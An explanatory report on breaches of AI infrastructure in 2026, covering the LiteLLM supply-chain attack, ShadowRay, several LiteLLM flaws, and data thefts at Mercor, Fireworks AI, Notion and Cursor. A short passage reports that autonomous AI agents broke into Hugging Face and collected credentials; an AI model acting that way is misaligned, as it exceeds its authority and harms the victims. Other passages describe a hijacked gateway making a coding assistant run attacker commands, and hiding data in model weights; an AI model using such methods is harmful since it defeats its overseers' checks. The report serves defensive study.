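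LiteLLM could also have limited the breach by not letting the Agent Platform use the owner's token. The platform only had to propose changes, so LiteLLM could have given it its own account with permission to do that in a few repositories. An intruder with that account's token couldn't have switched off the approval rules for releases, so they couldn't have published anything through the pipeline with the token alone.

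Even with a restricted token, the intruder might still have been able to steal more credentials. An agent that proposes code must be able to upload it, and many pipelines test whatever the agent uploads. GitHub has a separate permission for changing the pipeline's instructions, and withholding it would have blocked jobs written to send out secrets. But if the pipeline gives ordinary tests access to its secrets, an altered test can read them. Restricting the agent's token would therefore have worked best if the pipeline also kept secrets away from unapproved code.

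Making the owner's token expire sooner would probably have helped less. The token worked for at least 11 days, from 10 to 21 October, and one that expired after eight hours would have been useless on the night of the release. But the Agent Platform would have needed a new token to keep working, and the attacker could have returned to steal that one too as long as the master key was valid.

The automated pipeline had access to the two engineers' personal login tokens. If it had used its own identity instead, the attacker wouldn't have found those tokens there. The attack would then have been more conspicuous, but it might still have succeeded. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token alone was enough to weaken or remove the approval requirement. They think the attacker used several accounts to make the records look like normal teamwork.

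### Why the changes made after March didn't prevent it

In March the attackers stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token and uploaded their files outside the company's release process. LiteLLM then rebuilt that process. Its *Security Update* describes a new pipeline with isolated environments and a stricter separation between building and releasing software. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that releases went through a private repository, the company signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

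The company also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build pipeline. The pipeline proves its identity with a short-lived token each time, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal. This closed the route the attackers had used in March. But in October the attacker controlled the pipeline, and PyPI accepted the upload because it came from LiteLLM's own pipeline.

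The signatures failed for the same reason. A valid signature proves that LiteLLM's pipeline produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the pipeline used the right code. According to Help Net Security, the build records for the Docker image named the source as Berri-AI/litellm. The correct name, BerriAI/litellm, has no hyphen, so a customer whose software compared the two would have had grounds to reject the image even though its signature was valid.

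Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases with "keyless" signing, which relies on the pipeline's identity and a short-lived certificate instead of a stored key. This leaves one fewer permanent secret to steal, but it wouldn't have changed the outcome in October, because the attacker didn't need to steal the signing key.

The laptop rule might have been more of an obstacle if LiteLLM had not relaxed it that same week. The company wanted to ship bug fixes more often, so it temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had been inside since 10 October and may have been waiting for such an opportunity, or the timing may have been luck. With the rule in place, the attacker would have had to disable it using the owner's token, which would have left another suspicious entry in the records, although nobody was watching closely enough that night to react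 to the first ones.

LiteLLM had protected its releases from outsiders but not from its owner's account, which was the more basic problem. It announced the new release pipeline on 30 March and opened an early version of its agent platform to the public on 8 May. LiteLLM's own copy of the platform held a token that could override every rule in the release process. A review of the pipeline alone would have missed this token, because the platform, which the company described as an experiment, wasn't part of that process.

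An outside audit didn't prevent the attack either. The leaked key still worked on 8 September, when LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of a company's security controls over a period of time. The unrevoked key doesn't contradict the report, because the audit may have covered an earlier period and auditors usually check samples rather than every key.

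## How do exposed ML servers and gateways give up keys and data?

An attacker doesn't need a stolen key if a server doesn't require one. Some machine-learning servers run any code that anyone sends them, and others check that a key is valid but not what its owner is allowed to do.

Security engineers call these two checks authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by requiring a password or a key, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The team that summarises doctors' letters might let all four members log in to the training server but allow only one to delete the dataset. A server without authentication can't identify its users, so it has to give them all the same permissions. If it has authentication but no authorisation, a trainee's account can do as much as the administrator's.

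A team can also set up its network so that only machines in its own office or private cloud can reach the server. This protection fails if somebody changes a firewall rule or copies a configuration that opens the server to the internet. It also doesn't stop a thief who controls a laptop inside the network.

### Ray and the disputed flaw

Ray is a free framework that spreads a Python program across many machines. Many companies use it to train and run models, and its developer, Anyscale, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. People send work to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, which runs the commands they send. Ray didn't check who sent them, so anyone who could reach the cluster's dashboard over the network could run programs there.

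In late 2023 security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, the open Jobs API, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the CVE catalog of publicly known software flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the official description, which includes Anyscale's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

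Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring programs as they run, explained Anyscale's reasoning in March 2024. Ray exists to run code that its users send, so Anyscale considered this a feature. Ray's documentation told users to provide security outside the cluster, with firewalls and isolated networks. Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have authorisation, but said adding it would be complicated and might break existing programs.

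This position is reasonable for a cluster on a closed network, but Oligo Security found that many ready-made configurations, including the one in Ray's official Kubernetes guide, made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on. Someone who followed the guide on a machine with a public address could expose the cluster to the internet without noticing. The industry experts Oligo Security spoke to hadn't heard of the flaw or the Jobs API.

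The dispute also made the problem harder to notice, because many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws. Google's OSV database had no entry for it when Oligo Security looked. It now has one, *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2*, which links to Ray's documentation on token authentication. Ray can therefore require a token today, but that doesn't protect an old cluster whose owner changes nothing.

### What the first attackers took

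Oligo Security named the attacks that used this flaw ShadowRay. It found hundreds of hacked clusters, containing thousands of servers in total, at medical companies, universities and other organisations. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

The attackers mostly seem to have wanted computing power. They installed cryptocurrency miners on machines that could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent. Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars, but that figure does not measure the victims' losses.

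The evidence about stolen data comes largely from Ray's dashboard, which keeps a history of the jobs people have run. The researchers could therefore read many of the attackers' commands. On several occasions the attackers had successfully displayed the file where Linux keeps password hashes, which is good evidence that they obtained these scrambled versions of passwords and could try to crack them.

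The researchers also found tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe, along with database passwords and SSH keys. Some of the Hugging Face tokens let anyone who held them replace existing models, which would have made a supply-chain attack possible. Many clusters also had broad access to their owners' cloud accounts.

Oligo Security describes all this as "leaked", but for most of it the company shows only that an intruder could have read it. The job history doesn't establish whether the intruders did, because they also opened reverse shells, and commands typed there would probably not appear in Ray's list of jobs. The owner of a hacked cluster should therefore replace every key on it, even though most of those keys are not confirmed stolen.

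### The second wave, November 2025

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo Security researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a new campaign that exploited the same flaw. They think that different people, using the name IronErn440, were behind it and that it may have begun in September 2024.

The new attackers had automated much more of the work. They used hacked clusters to search the internet for other open Ray dashboards, and used Ray's own scheduling to start their malware on every machine in a cluster. The malware fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for hosting code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

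They also tried harder to stay hidden. They set their mining program to use about 60% of a cluster's capacity, and on some machines Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while the miner was using them. When their scripts failed, the dashboard also displayed detailed error messages that helped the attackers correct the mistakes.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers copied the login for a MySQL database from a cluster's settings. The login gave full control of the database, which a company was using in a live product. The researchers don't report that anyone then copied the database.

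They also found the weights of private models on some machines. One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. At one gigabit per second, copying the archive would take about half an hour, and one of the attackers' reverse shells stayed open for 22 hours. The theft was therefore feasible, but Lumelsky and Elbaz only say that attackers could have stolen such files. (They also say the archive would expand to petabytes. That would mean compressing the files to less than a four-thousandth of their size, so it's probably a mistake.)

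| Campaign | Shown to have been taken | Within the attackers' reach |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, reported March 2024 | Password hashes, computing power | Tokens for AI and payment services, database passwords, SSH keys, cloud accounts, models |
| ShadowRay 2.0, reported November 2025 | A database login, computing power | Cloud credentials, model weights, source code, datasets, users' requests |

### How many servers are exposed?

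Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet in November 2025 at more than 230,000 in their introduction and over 200,000 in a later passage. The data came from Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records the responses.

It is less clear how much the number of exposed servers has grown. They say only a few thousand were exposed at the time of the first campaign, but they also call the increase tenfold, which would imply about 20,000.

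A scan like this shows that something resembling a Ray dashboard responded at an address on a given day, but not whether the machine belonged to a company or a student, held any keys, or had been broken into. Some of the 200,000 were honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that "a portion" were vulnerable or already hacked, but didn't say how many. One cluster may also appear at several addresses, and rented machines often change addresses. Even if only one in a hundred were a genuine open cluster, there would be about 2,000.

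Scans such as Shodan's also miss clusters behind company firewalls, although malware on an employee's laptop may be able to reach them.

### What an AI gateway stores

An attacker who breaks into a Ray cluster can take whatever its owner left on it, while an AI gateway stores a company's keys to AI providers by design. The gateway issues each user or program a separate key, which LiteLLM calls a virtual key. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the virtual key and its spending limit, adds the right provider's key and forwards the request.

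A gateway can make theft from laptops much less serious. Suppose a company has 30 engineers and uses four providers. Without a gateway, there may be 120 copies of provider keys on its laptops. With one, each laptop needs only a virtual key. If an infostealer takes that key, its budget limits how much the thief can spend, and the company can cancel the key without disturbing the other 29 engineers.

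The disadvantage is that the gateway stores all the provider keys in one place. In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security firm Sysdig, Clark (2026) writes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly limit of tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and credentials for Amazon's AI service. He gives no figures for how common this is. If one provider cancelled its key, a thief with such a record could still use the others. The database can also contain the virtual keys, which work from any address by default, and settings that typically include the gateway's master key and database password.

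Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, which Clark doesn't mention, and that the decryption key is on the server. Somebody who copied only the database might therefore be unable to read the provider keys, but somebody who controlled the server could. Provider keys in the server's configuration file or environment variables aren't encrypted.

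A thief who controls the server can also read the prompts and answers that pass through it, including any customer data or source code that people have pasted in. If the company also uses the gateway to connect AI agents to other services, the thief may get the credentials for those services. Obsidian Security demonstrated that a hijacked gateway could change a model's answers so that a coding assistant ran an attacker's commands on a developer's computer.

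### Three flaws in LiteLLM

In 2026, researchers disclosed several serious flaws in LiteLLM's gateway. Three of them show different ways a server's checks can fail.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker needed | Fixed in version | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The check on keys let outsiders query the database | A network connection to the gateway | 1.83.7 | Attempts from 26 April, CISA listing on 8 May |
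| CVE-2026-42271 | No check on the user's role | Any valid key | 1.83.7 | CISA listing on 8 June, later attempts on honeypots |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Users could give their own keys extra permissions | An ordinary user's account | 1.83.14 | A researchers' demonstration |

#### A way into the database without a key

CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway authenticated callers. LiteLLM looked up each key in its database by inserting whatever the caller had sent directly into the query, so a specially written "key" could change the query and retrieve other information. An attacker didn't need a real key, because the flaw was in the key check itself. This kind of attack is called SQL injection, after the language of such queries, and programmers have known how to prevent it for decades.

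LiteLLM says that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 were affected and that the practical impact depended on how a company had set up its gateway and database.

Clark reports that the first attempt to use the flaw came 36 hours and seven minutes after the warning entered GitHub's global database of security advisories, which supplies many companies' automatic alerts. The warning appeared there on a Friday afternoon (UTC) and the attempt came early on Sunday, so a team that read its alerts only on weekdays had very little time to update. But LiteLLM had published the same warning on its own project page on 20 April, more than five days before the attempt, so a company that followed the project directly had much longer.

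The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings, using LiteLLM's exact table names. Clark infers that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. He concludes that AI gateways' databases are "now an explicit objective", but one attacker is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark says this was not a confirmed break-in.

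Stronger evidence came on 8 May, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)*, the deadline for fixing it was three days later. The entry doesn't name any victims or describe what they lost.

LiteLLM recommends that companies whose gateways were open to the internet check the database's query history for signs of an attack, while Clark recommends replacing every key even if there are no such signs. Clark's advice is safer, because many databases don't record every query unless someone has set them up to.

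#### Any valid key was enough

LiteLLM can also connect AI agents to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Users could test a new connection before saving it. According to GCVE (2026), a public record of software flaws, the test could run a program of the user's choice on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key but not that they were an administrator, so anyone with a low-level key could run commands with all the gateway's permissions. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

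In a notice about a related flaw in the same functions, LiteLLM stressed that an attacker would have needed a valid key. That requirement rules out a stranger who finds the gateway on the internet, but it offers less protection against attackers who use infostealers, which collect keys from developers' laptops every day. The gateway's main advantage was that a stolen virtual key could do little harm, and this flaw removed that advantage.

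Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its list on 8 June and set a two-week deadline. Attackers were still trying to exploit it on 7 November, when honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors the internet for attacks, recorded 167 connections, according to GCVE. These attempts on decoys don't show that any company was breached.

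#### A restriction that granted permissions

The last of the three, CVE-2026-47101, was an authorisation error. LiteLLM gives users different roles, and ordinary users can create virtual keys for themselves. When creating a key, a user can list the functions it gives access to. This list should only narrow the key's permissions, for instance so that a program can call models but do nothing else.

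LiteLLM saved the list without checking it against the user's own role. Obsidian Security found that another part of the gateway then treated the list as sufficient permission, so an ordinary user could get a key that reached the administrators' functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10.

Some administrator functions made no further check because their programmers had assumed that only administrators could reach them. Obsidian Security combined this flaw with two others to go from an ordinary account to full control of the server. It rates the combination 9.9, but describes a demonstration rather than a criminal attack.

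The repair took longer than fixing a single programming error would have, because the same unchecked list appeared in several places. Obsidian Security reported the problems on 19 February and says that version 1.83.14, the first with all the fixes, came out on 25 April. The Hacker News (2026) gives the release date as 2 May, the date on GitHub. Companies that had updated because of the database flaw were still exposed to these problems if they had installed 1.83.7 or 1.83.10, the version LiteLLM recommended in its notice about that flaw.

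Software usually has more known flaws when more people examine it, so several serious flaws in a few months don't prove that LiteLLM is less secure than other gateways. After the March attack, the company hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It learned of the database flaw through that programme.

Even in updated versions, a gateway administrator can make the gateway start programs on its server, because connecting some tools requires this. Obsidian Security therefore advises companies to treat a gateway administrator as having full access to the server. A thief who uses an infostealer to take an administrator's key from a laptop could gain the same access without exploiting a software flaw.

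## Has training data or a model actually been stolen?

An AI company has confirmed that thieves copied data it could have used for training. The evidence that models have been stolen is weaker. Fireworks AI says intruders accessed unfinished models belonging to some of its customers, but it hasn't named the customers or made clear whether anyone copied the files.

A company that reports "access" to a dataset knows that an intruder could open it, and perhaps did. If the company says that somebody copied the data, it has usually found some record of the transfer. News reports tend to call both theft, and sometimes also use the word when a gang merely claims to have stolen data.

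### Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been customers, so a thief who got into Mercor's systems could learn about the plans of several competitors.

Mercor confirmed a breach in early April 2026. It told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the previous month's attack on LiteLLM, and that outside forensic experts were investigating. It didn't explain how the attackers got from LiteLLM to its data. The malware in LiteLLM targeted credentials, so if the attackers took a large amount of data, they probably did so later, by logging in to Mercor's systems with stolen credentials.

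#### The claim of four terabytes

Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking people out of their passwords, soon claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and began auctioning it on criminal forums. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, had started working with Lapsus$. That would explain where the gang got the data, but nobody had established it when Nolan wrote, and Mercor didn't answer her questions about the gang.

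The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) divides the four terabytes into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It says that Mercor itself found this much data exposed, but in the next sentence attributes the figures to court filings and the hackers. Mercor's statements quoted in the press give no total. The court filings add little evidence, because the plaintiffs can't inspect Mercor's systems and may have taken the figures from the hackers.

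Lapsus$ also published samples, including what looked like Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the samples are genuine, the gang had at least some of Mercor's data, but a few files can't show how much more it holds. A total of four terabytes is feasible, since copying that much would take about nine hours at one gigabit per second.

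Nearly three-quarters of the claimed data is interviews and identity documents, and the breakdown does not list datasets made for customers. Those datasets may be in the source code or the database, or Lapsus$ may not have them. According to Nolan, reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets are unconfirmed.

#### What the customers did

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. It had not commented publicly as of 4 April, according to The Next Web's article, which relies on reporting by Wired. Later that month a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects with Mercor going. The Next Web reports an investigation at Anthropic too, but also says Anthropic hadn't publicly commented on its exposure.

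The customers seem to have worried mainly about their methods, such as how they choose examples and what they tell the people who label them. The team that summarises doctors' letters might instruct its reviewers to reject any summary that leaves out a change of medication. A competitor that got hold of those instructions would learn what the team considers a good summary, and could apply the same rules to its own letters without needing the team's dataset.

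Meta's decision shows that it took this risk seriously, but the decision is weak evidence of what the thieves had. Meta stopped work within days of the breach becoming public, when the forensic investigation had barely started.

The pause seems to have lasted, since in July *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described the breach as having cost Mercor its business with Meta. Mercor was then in talks that would double its valuation from $10 billion, so investors were apparently less worried. No findings from the forensic investigation appear to be public, so it is about as unclear as it was in April whether the thieves got customers' data.

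#### The lawsuits

On 1 April, Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor, saying it had left more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft and fraud. The breach may have exposed their names and Social Security numbers. The complaint dates the LiteLLM incident to 27 March, but the malicious versions appeared and PyPI blocked them three days earlier, so the complaint's details need checking against other sources.

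By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions. The plaintiffs say the stolen data includes recordings of job interviews, biometric data from contractors' faces and screenshots of their computers. They also allege that Mercor used the recorded interviews to train AI models. If so, some of the three terabytes of video was training data. Mercor says it "strongly" disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

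### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI had two separate break-ins in October 2026, and many reports treat them as one.

The company detected the first intrusion on 6 October, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Someone had used internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. TechRadar reports that Uber's letter to its drivers describes the credentials as the login of an employee at its provider. An infostealer or a phishing message could have captured the login, and the company's statements quoted in the press don't mention malware.

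The second break-in started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Inc. Russia dates the provider's security problem to 23 October. The next day, the intruders used their access to enter Fireworks' development systems and run programs there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day. The intruders reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

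| | First break-in | Second break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Detected 6 October | 23 to 24 October |
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials | A cloud provider that hosted development machines |
| What Fireworks says it affected | Customers' secrets, billing information, some datasets and unfinished models | Additional customer data |
| Uber drivers' data | Yes | No sign of it |
| Notion AI chats | Probably not | Probably |
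| Cursor's access key | Possibly | Possibly |

#### Datasets and unfinished models

The incomplete models were affected in the first break-in. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. In November the company updated this account to report "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers. Bloomberg's report also links the datasets and incomplete models to the first break-in.

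Two other reports mention model weights without making clear which break-in exposed them. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* lists weights and datasets of certain customers, and Inc. Russia mentions weights just after describing the October 24 intrusion. These weights may belong to the same unfinished models, since a model consists largely of weights. But the second break-in could also have exposed models, because Fireworks' phrase "additional customer data" is broad enough to include them.

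An unfinished model is probably one of the checkpoints that Fireworks keeps for its customers. A checkpoint from the last hour of training may work almost as well as the finished model, but one from the first hour may hardly differ from the model the customer started with. Fireworks specialises in open models, which anyone can download, so in many cases the thief would gain only the customer's additional training. That could still be valuable if the customer had trained the model on private records.

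Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that steals and sells access to language models, and doesn't think the intruders came for models or datasets. TechRadar suggests that Uber's data was a bonus. Whittaker reports in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that no known group had claimed the theft by mid-November. A group that mainly wants access keys may still copy other files in case they are valuable.

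#### Uber's drivers

Judging by the dates, Uber's data was stolen in the first break-in. According to a notice Uber filed in California, its provider reported the theft on 9 October, two weeks before the trouble at the cloud provider. Gil reports that Uber determined on 13 October that the intruders had accessed drivers' personal information. Uber has since confirmed that the provider that reported the theft was Fireworks.

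The known number of victims has risen from 7,870 drivers in the first reports to nearly 150,000 in the most recent count, from Inc. Russia. The first reports covered only three states: South Carolina (3,430), Massachusetts (2,567) and Rhode Island (1,873). Inc. Russia lists names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers among the stolen data. Uber said in its California notice that it had found no misuse.

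The theft of drivers' personal data from Fireworks, an AI company, is confirmed, but the data may not have been training data. Uber told Whittaker that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data" and referred him to Fireworks, which didn't answer his questions. Fireworks trains, tests and runs models for its customers, and it could have held the drivers' records for any of these purposes.

#### Notion's chats

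Notion makes a program for notes, documents and project plans, with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' questions, and to sort users' queries by subject for Insights, a feature that gives companies statistics on their use of AI. The thieves obtained transcripts of chats connected with Insights. They didn't get into Notion's own systems, and the company preliminarily concluded that users' saved notes were safe.

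UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives a timeline based on Notion's announcement. Fireworks told its partners about the unauthorised access on the evening of 2 November, when it was initially thought to have affected only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and the list of stolen data was final on 8 November. Notion began telling customers the next day.

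The article then gives the cause as misuse of internal credentials, which was how the first break-in happened. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch, says instead that the attacker came through the cloud provider and Fireworks' development system. The UA.News explanation fits better, because Fireworks contacted its partners nine days after the second break-in but almost four weeks after it detected the first, and Bloomberg names Notion among the companies that were helping Fireworks deal with the second.

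Notion says the theft affected less than 1% of its workspaces. UA.News, in its account of the TechCrunch article, changes this to about 1% of users, which could be a very different number because a workspace may belong to one student or to a company with thousands of employees.

Most of the transcripts had no author's name or workspace number, so the thieves often can't tell whose they are. But the transcripts contain whatever people typed, including any passwords and API keys. A key can still work without a name attached, and Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered.

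### How Cursor's key led to a tampered extension

Cursor gave Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, which summarises Cursor's report of 13 November. The key let the attacker read files in the bucket but not change them.

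The bucket contained session traces, mostly from 2025, which are records of what Cursor's coding agents did for users. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that the traces came from people who hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training. Neither article says whether Cursor had trained a model on these traces. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company confirming that a thief copied the kind of data it trains on.

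Cursor says the stolen traces came from less than 0.05% of its users and contained readable API credentials belonging to less than 0.01% of its customers.

The attacker used those few credentials to get into several online services that Cursor uses to run its business. Some of the credentials therefore probably belonged to Cursor's own staff, who presumably use the editor as well. In these services the attacker found archived source code, usage figures, customers' contact details, summaries of conversations with agents, and some messages to customer support. Some customers had included passwords or keys in those messages, so the attacker obtained still more credentials.

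Cursor's monitoring picked up the unusual activity. The company revoked the Fireworks key, replaced exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. But by then the attacker had a credential for publishing extensions (add-ons for the editor) in Cursor's marketplace.

#### The extension

On 29 October the attacker used that credential to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a tampered copy. The copy was online from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor says at most 5,000 users received it.

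The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to install a backdoor by adding the attacker's SSH key to the machine's accepted keys, then opening a connection to the attacker's server. This failed on many Windows and Mac computers because the backdoor needed the machine's SSH service to be running, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to start it.

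The extension was only partly an infostealer. It sent the attacker the user's name, email address and network address, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to contain secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). An attacker can't log in with a name such as "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY", but can use a list of such names to decide which of 5,000 machines to search first. Calum Hall of Phorion, the security firm that found the extension, made the same point.

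Cursor's investigation found that the attacker had put the tampered copy directly into Cursor's own stored copies of extensions. Early reports had placed it on Open VSX, a public marketplace that supplies extensions to Cursor and similar editors, but the investigation found that Open VSX was clean. Microsoft checked with Anthropic and reported that Anthropic hadn't been breached either.

It's still unclear which Fireworks break-in exposed Cursor's key. The first involved stored secrets, and an access key is a kind of secret. The second affected development machines, which might also have held the key, and Bloomberg named Cursor and Notion as partners in the response to it. The attacker published the extension five days after the second break-in. That would have been enough time to search the traces and try the credentials, but the key could also have been stolen earlier.

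### Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but hadn't yet determined whether the intrusion affected partners' or customers' data. The company didn't say in its statement what the internal datasets contained or whether anyone copied them.

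An autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, and then collected cloud credentials, as infostealers do. California is now suing OpenAI, whose agents were behind the attack, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

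### Grading the cases

In this table, "copied" means the victim says thieves took the data. "Accessed" means the company responsible for the data says only that intruders reached it or that the incident affected it. "Claimed" means the description of the stolen data comes from the thieves or from people suing the victim.

| Case | Data or models | Who says so | Way in | Infostealer involved? | Grade |
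|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Coding agents' session traces, available for training | Cursor | Key exposed by Fireworks AI | None reported in the theft of the traces | Copied |
| Notion | AI chat transcripts | Notion | Fireworks AI, probably through its cloud provider | None reported | Copied |
| Uber | Personal data of nearly 150,000 drivers, perhaps not training data | Uber, with the total from Inc. Russia | Login of a Fireworks AI employee | None reported | Copied |
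| Fireworks AI's customers | Datasets and unfinished models | Fireworks AI | Internal credentials | None reported | Accessed |
| Hugging Face | Internal datasets | Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | No, but the intruder collected credentials | Accessed |
| Mercor | Source code, user database, interviews, identity documents | Lapsus$ and plaintiffs, while Mercor confirms a breach | LiteLLM attack | Yes | Claimed |

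The evidence of theft is weaker for the ShadowRay campaigns than for any of these cases, because researchers showed only that attackers could have reached the model weights on the Ray clusters they hacked.

Mercor is the only victim that has tied its breach to an infostealer, but the evidence about what the thieves took is weakest in its case. The victims in the Fireworks cases have said much more about their losses, but nobody has publicly explained how the first intruder got an employee's login. If an infostealer on that employee's computer was responsible, malware would also have played a part in the Uber theft, and perhaps in Cursor's.

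None of the companies reports losing the finished weights of a leading model such as GPT or Claude. The closest thing to confirmation that a model was stolen is Fireworks' statement about unfinished models.

### Why data theft is harder to prove than token theft

A thief usually has to use a stolen token to make money from it, and the service that accepts the token can record each use. Wiz traced two companies' keys stolen from one of the AI platforms attacked in October. Infobae reports that someone tested each key within 30 minutes and used it several days later for hundreds of thousands of requests or more.

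Railway, which hosts other people's applications, had similar evidence after its own breach that month. Its database logs showed the intruder picking out settings whose names matched AI providers' keys. Railway estimated the unauthorised use of those keys at US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Owners can therefore often tell from their logs and bills when a thief used a token, from which network address, and what it cost.

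Someone who copies a dataset can train a model with it on their own machines, where the owner can't see the training. The original files remain in the owner's storage bucket and still work. If a competitor's model later seems suspiciously good at the same task, the explanation may be innocent. For example, both companies may have bought data from the same supplier.

Stolen credentials are also easier to match to an owner. An AWS key belongs to one account, and a saved login normally includes a web address. Hudson Rock used such details to connect the archive from the March LiteLLM attack with AWS, Samsung, Cisco, Salesforce and many other companies, Help Net Security reports. A match shows that credentials connected with a company were in the archive, not that anyone used them to break in. A file of model weights or a collection of letters often contains nothing that identifies its owner.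 A team can plant invented records in its data and watch for them to appear elsewhere, but it has to plant them before the theft.

The copying itself may not leave a useful record. Some cloud storage services log individual downloads only if the customer has turned on that logging. Even a logged download may not look unusual, because training jobs normally read a whole dataset, often several times.

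A company that says it has found "no evidence" of access to its data may have complete logs showing that nobody opened the files, or it may have few logs to check. Fireworks made such a statement about models and datasets in its first bulletin and had to correct it about a month later.

Disclosure laws also affect which thefts become public. US states require companies to notify people whose driving licence numbers have been stolen, and several publish the notices, which provided the first counts of affected Uber drivers. A company that loses a checkpoint or its data-labelling instructions generally has no similar duty to tell the public, and may want to hide the loss from competitors. Thefts of models and training methods are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests, but nobody knows how much more common.

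## Could a tampered tool or model carry training data out?

In the thefts described so far, the stolen data crossed a network to reach the attacker, so a firewall or a log had some chance of catching it. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that an attacker can sometimes avoid a suspicious transfer by tampering with a model, or with the software that trains it, so that the finished model contains private data. The victim then gives the attacker access to that data by publishing the weights or letting outsiders query the model.

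### Why a weights file has room to spare

A model usually stores each weight as a number of 16 or 32 bits. Changing the last bit alters the number very slightly, like changing the last digit of a long decimal. A program can therefore store other data in those bits with little effect on the model's answers and no change in the file's size. Using one bit in each of a billion weights gives 125 megabytes of storage. That is enough for over 40,000 doctor's letters of three kilobytes each, twice as many as the engineer in the earlier example had copied to her laptop.

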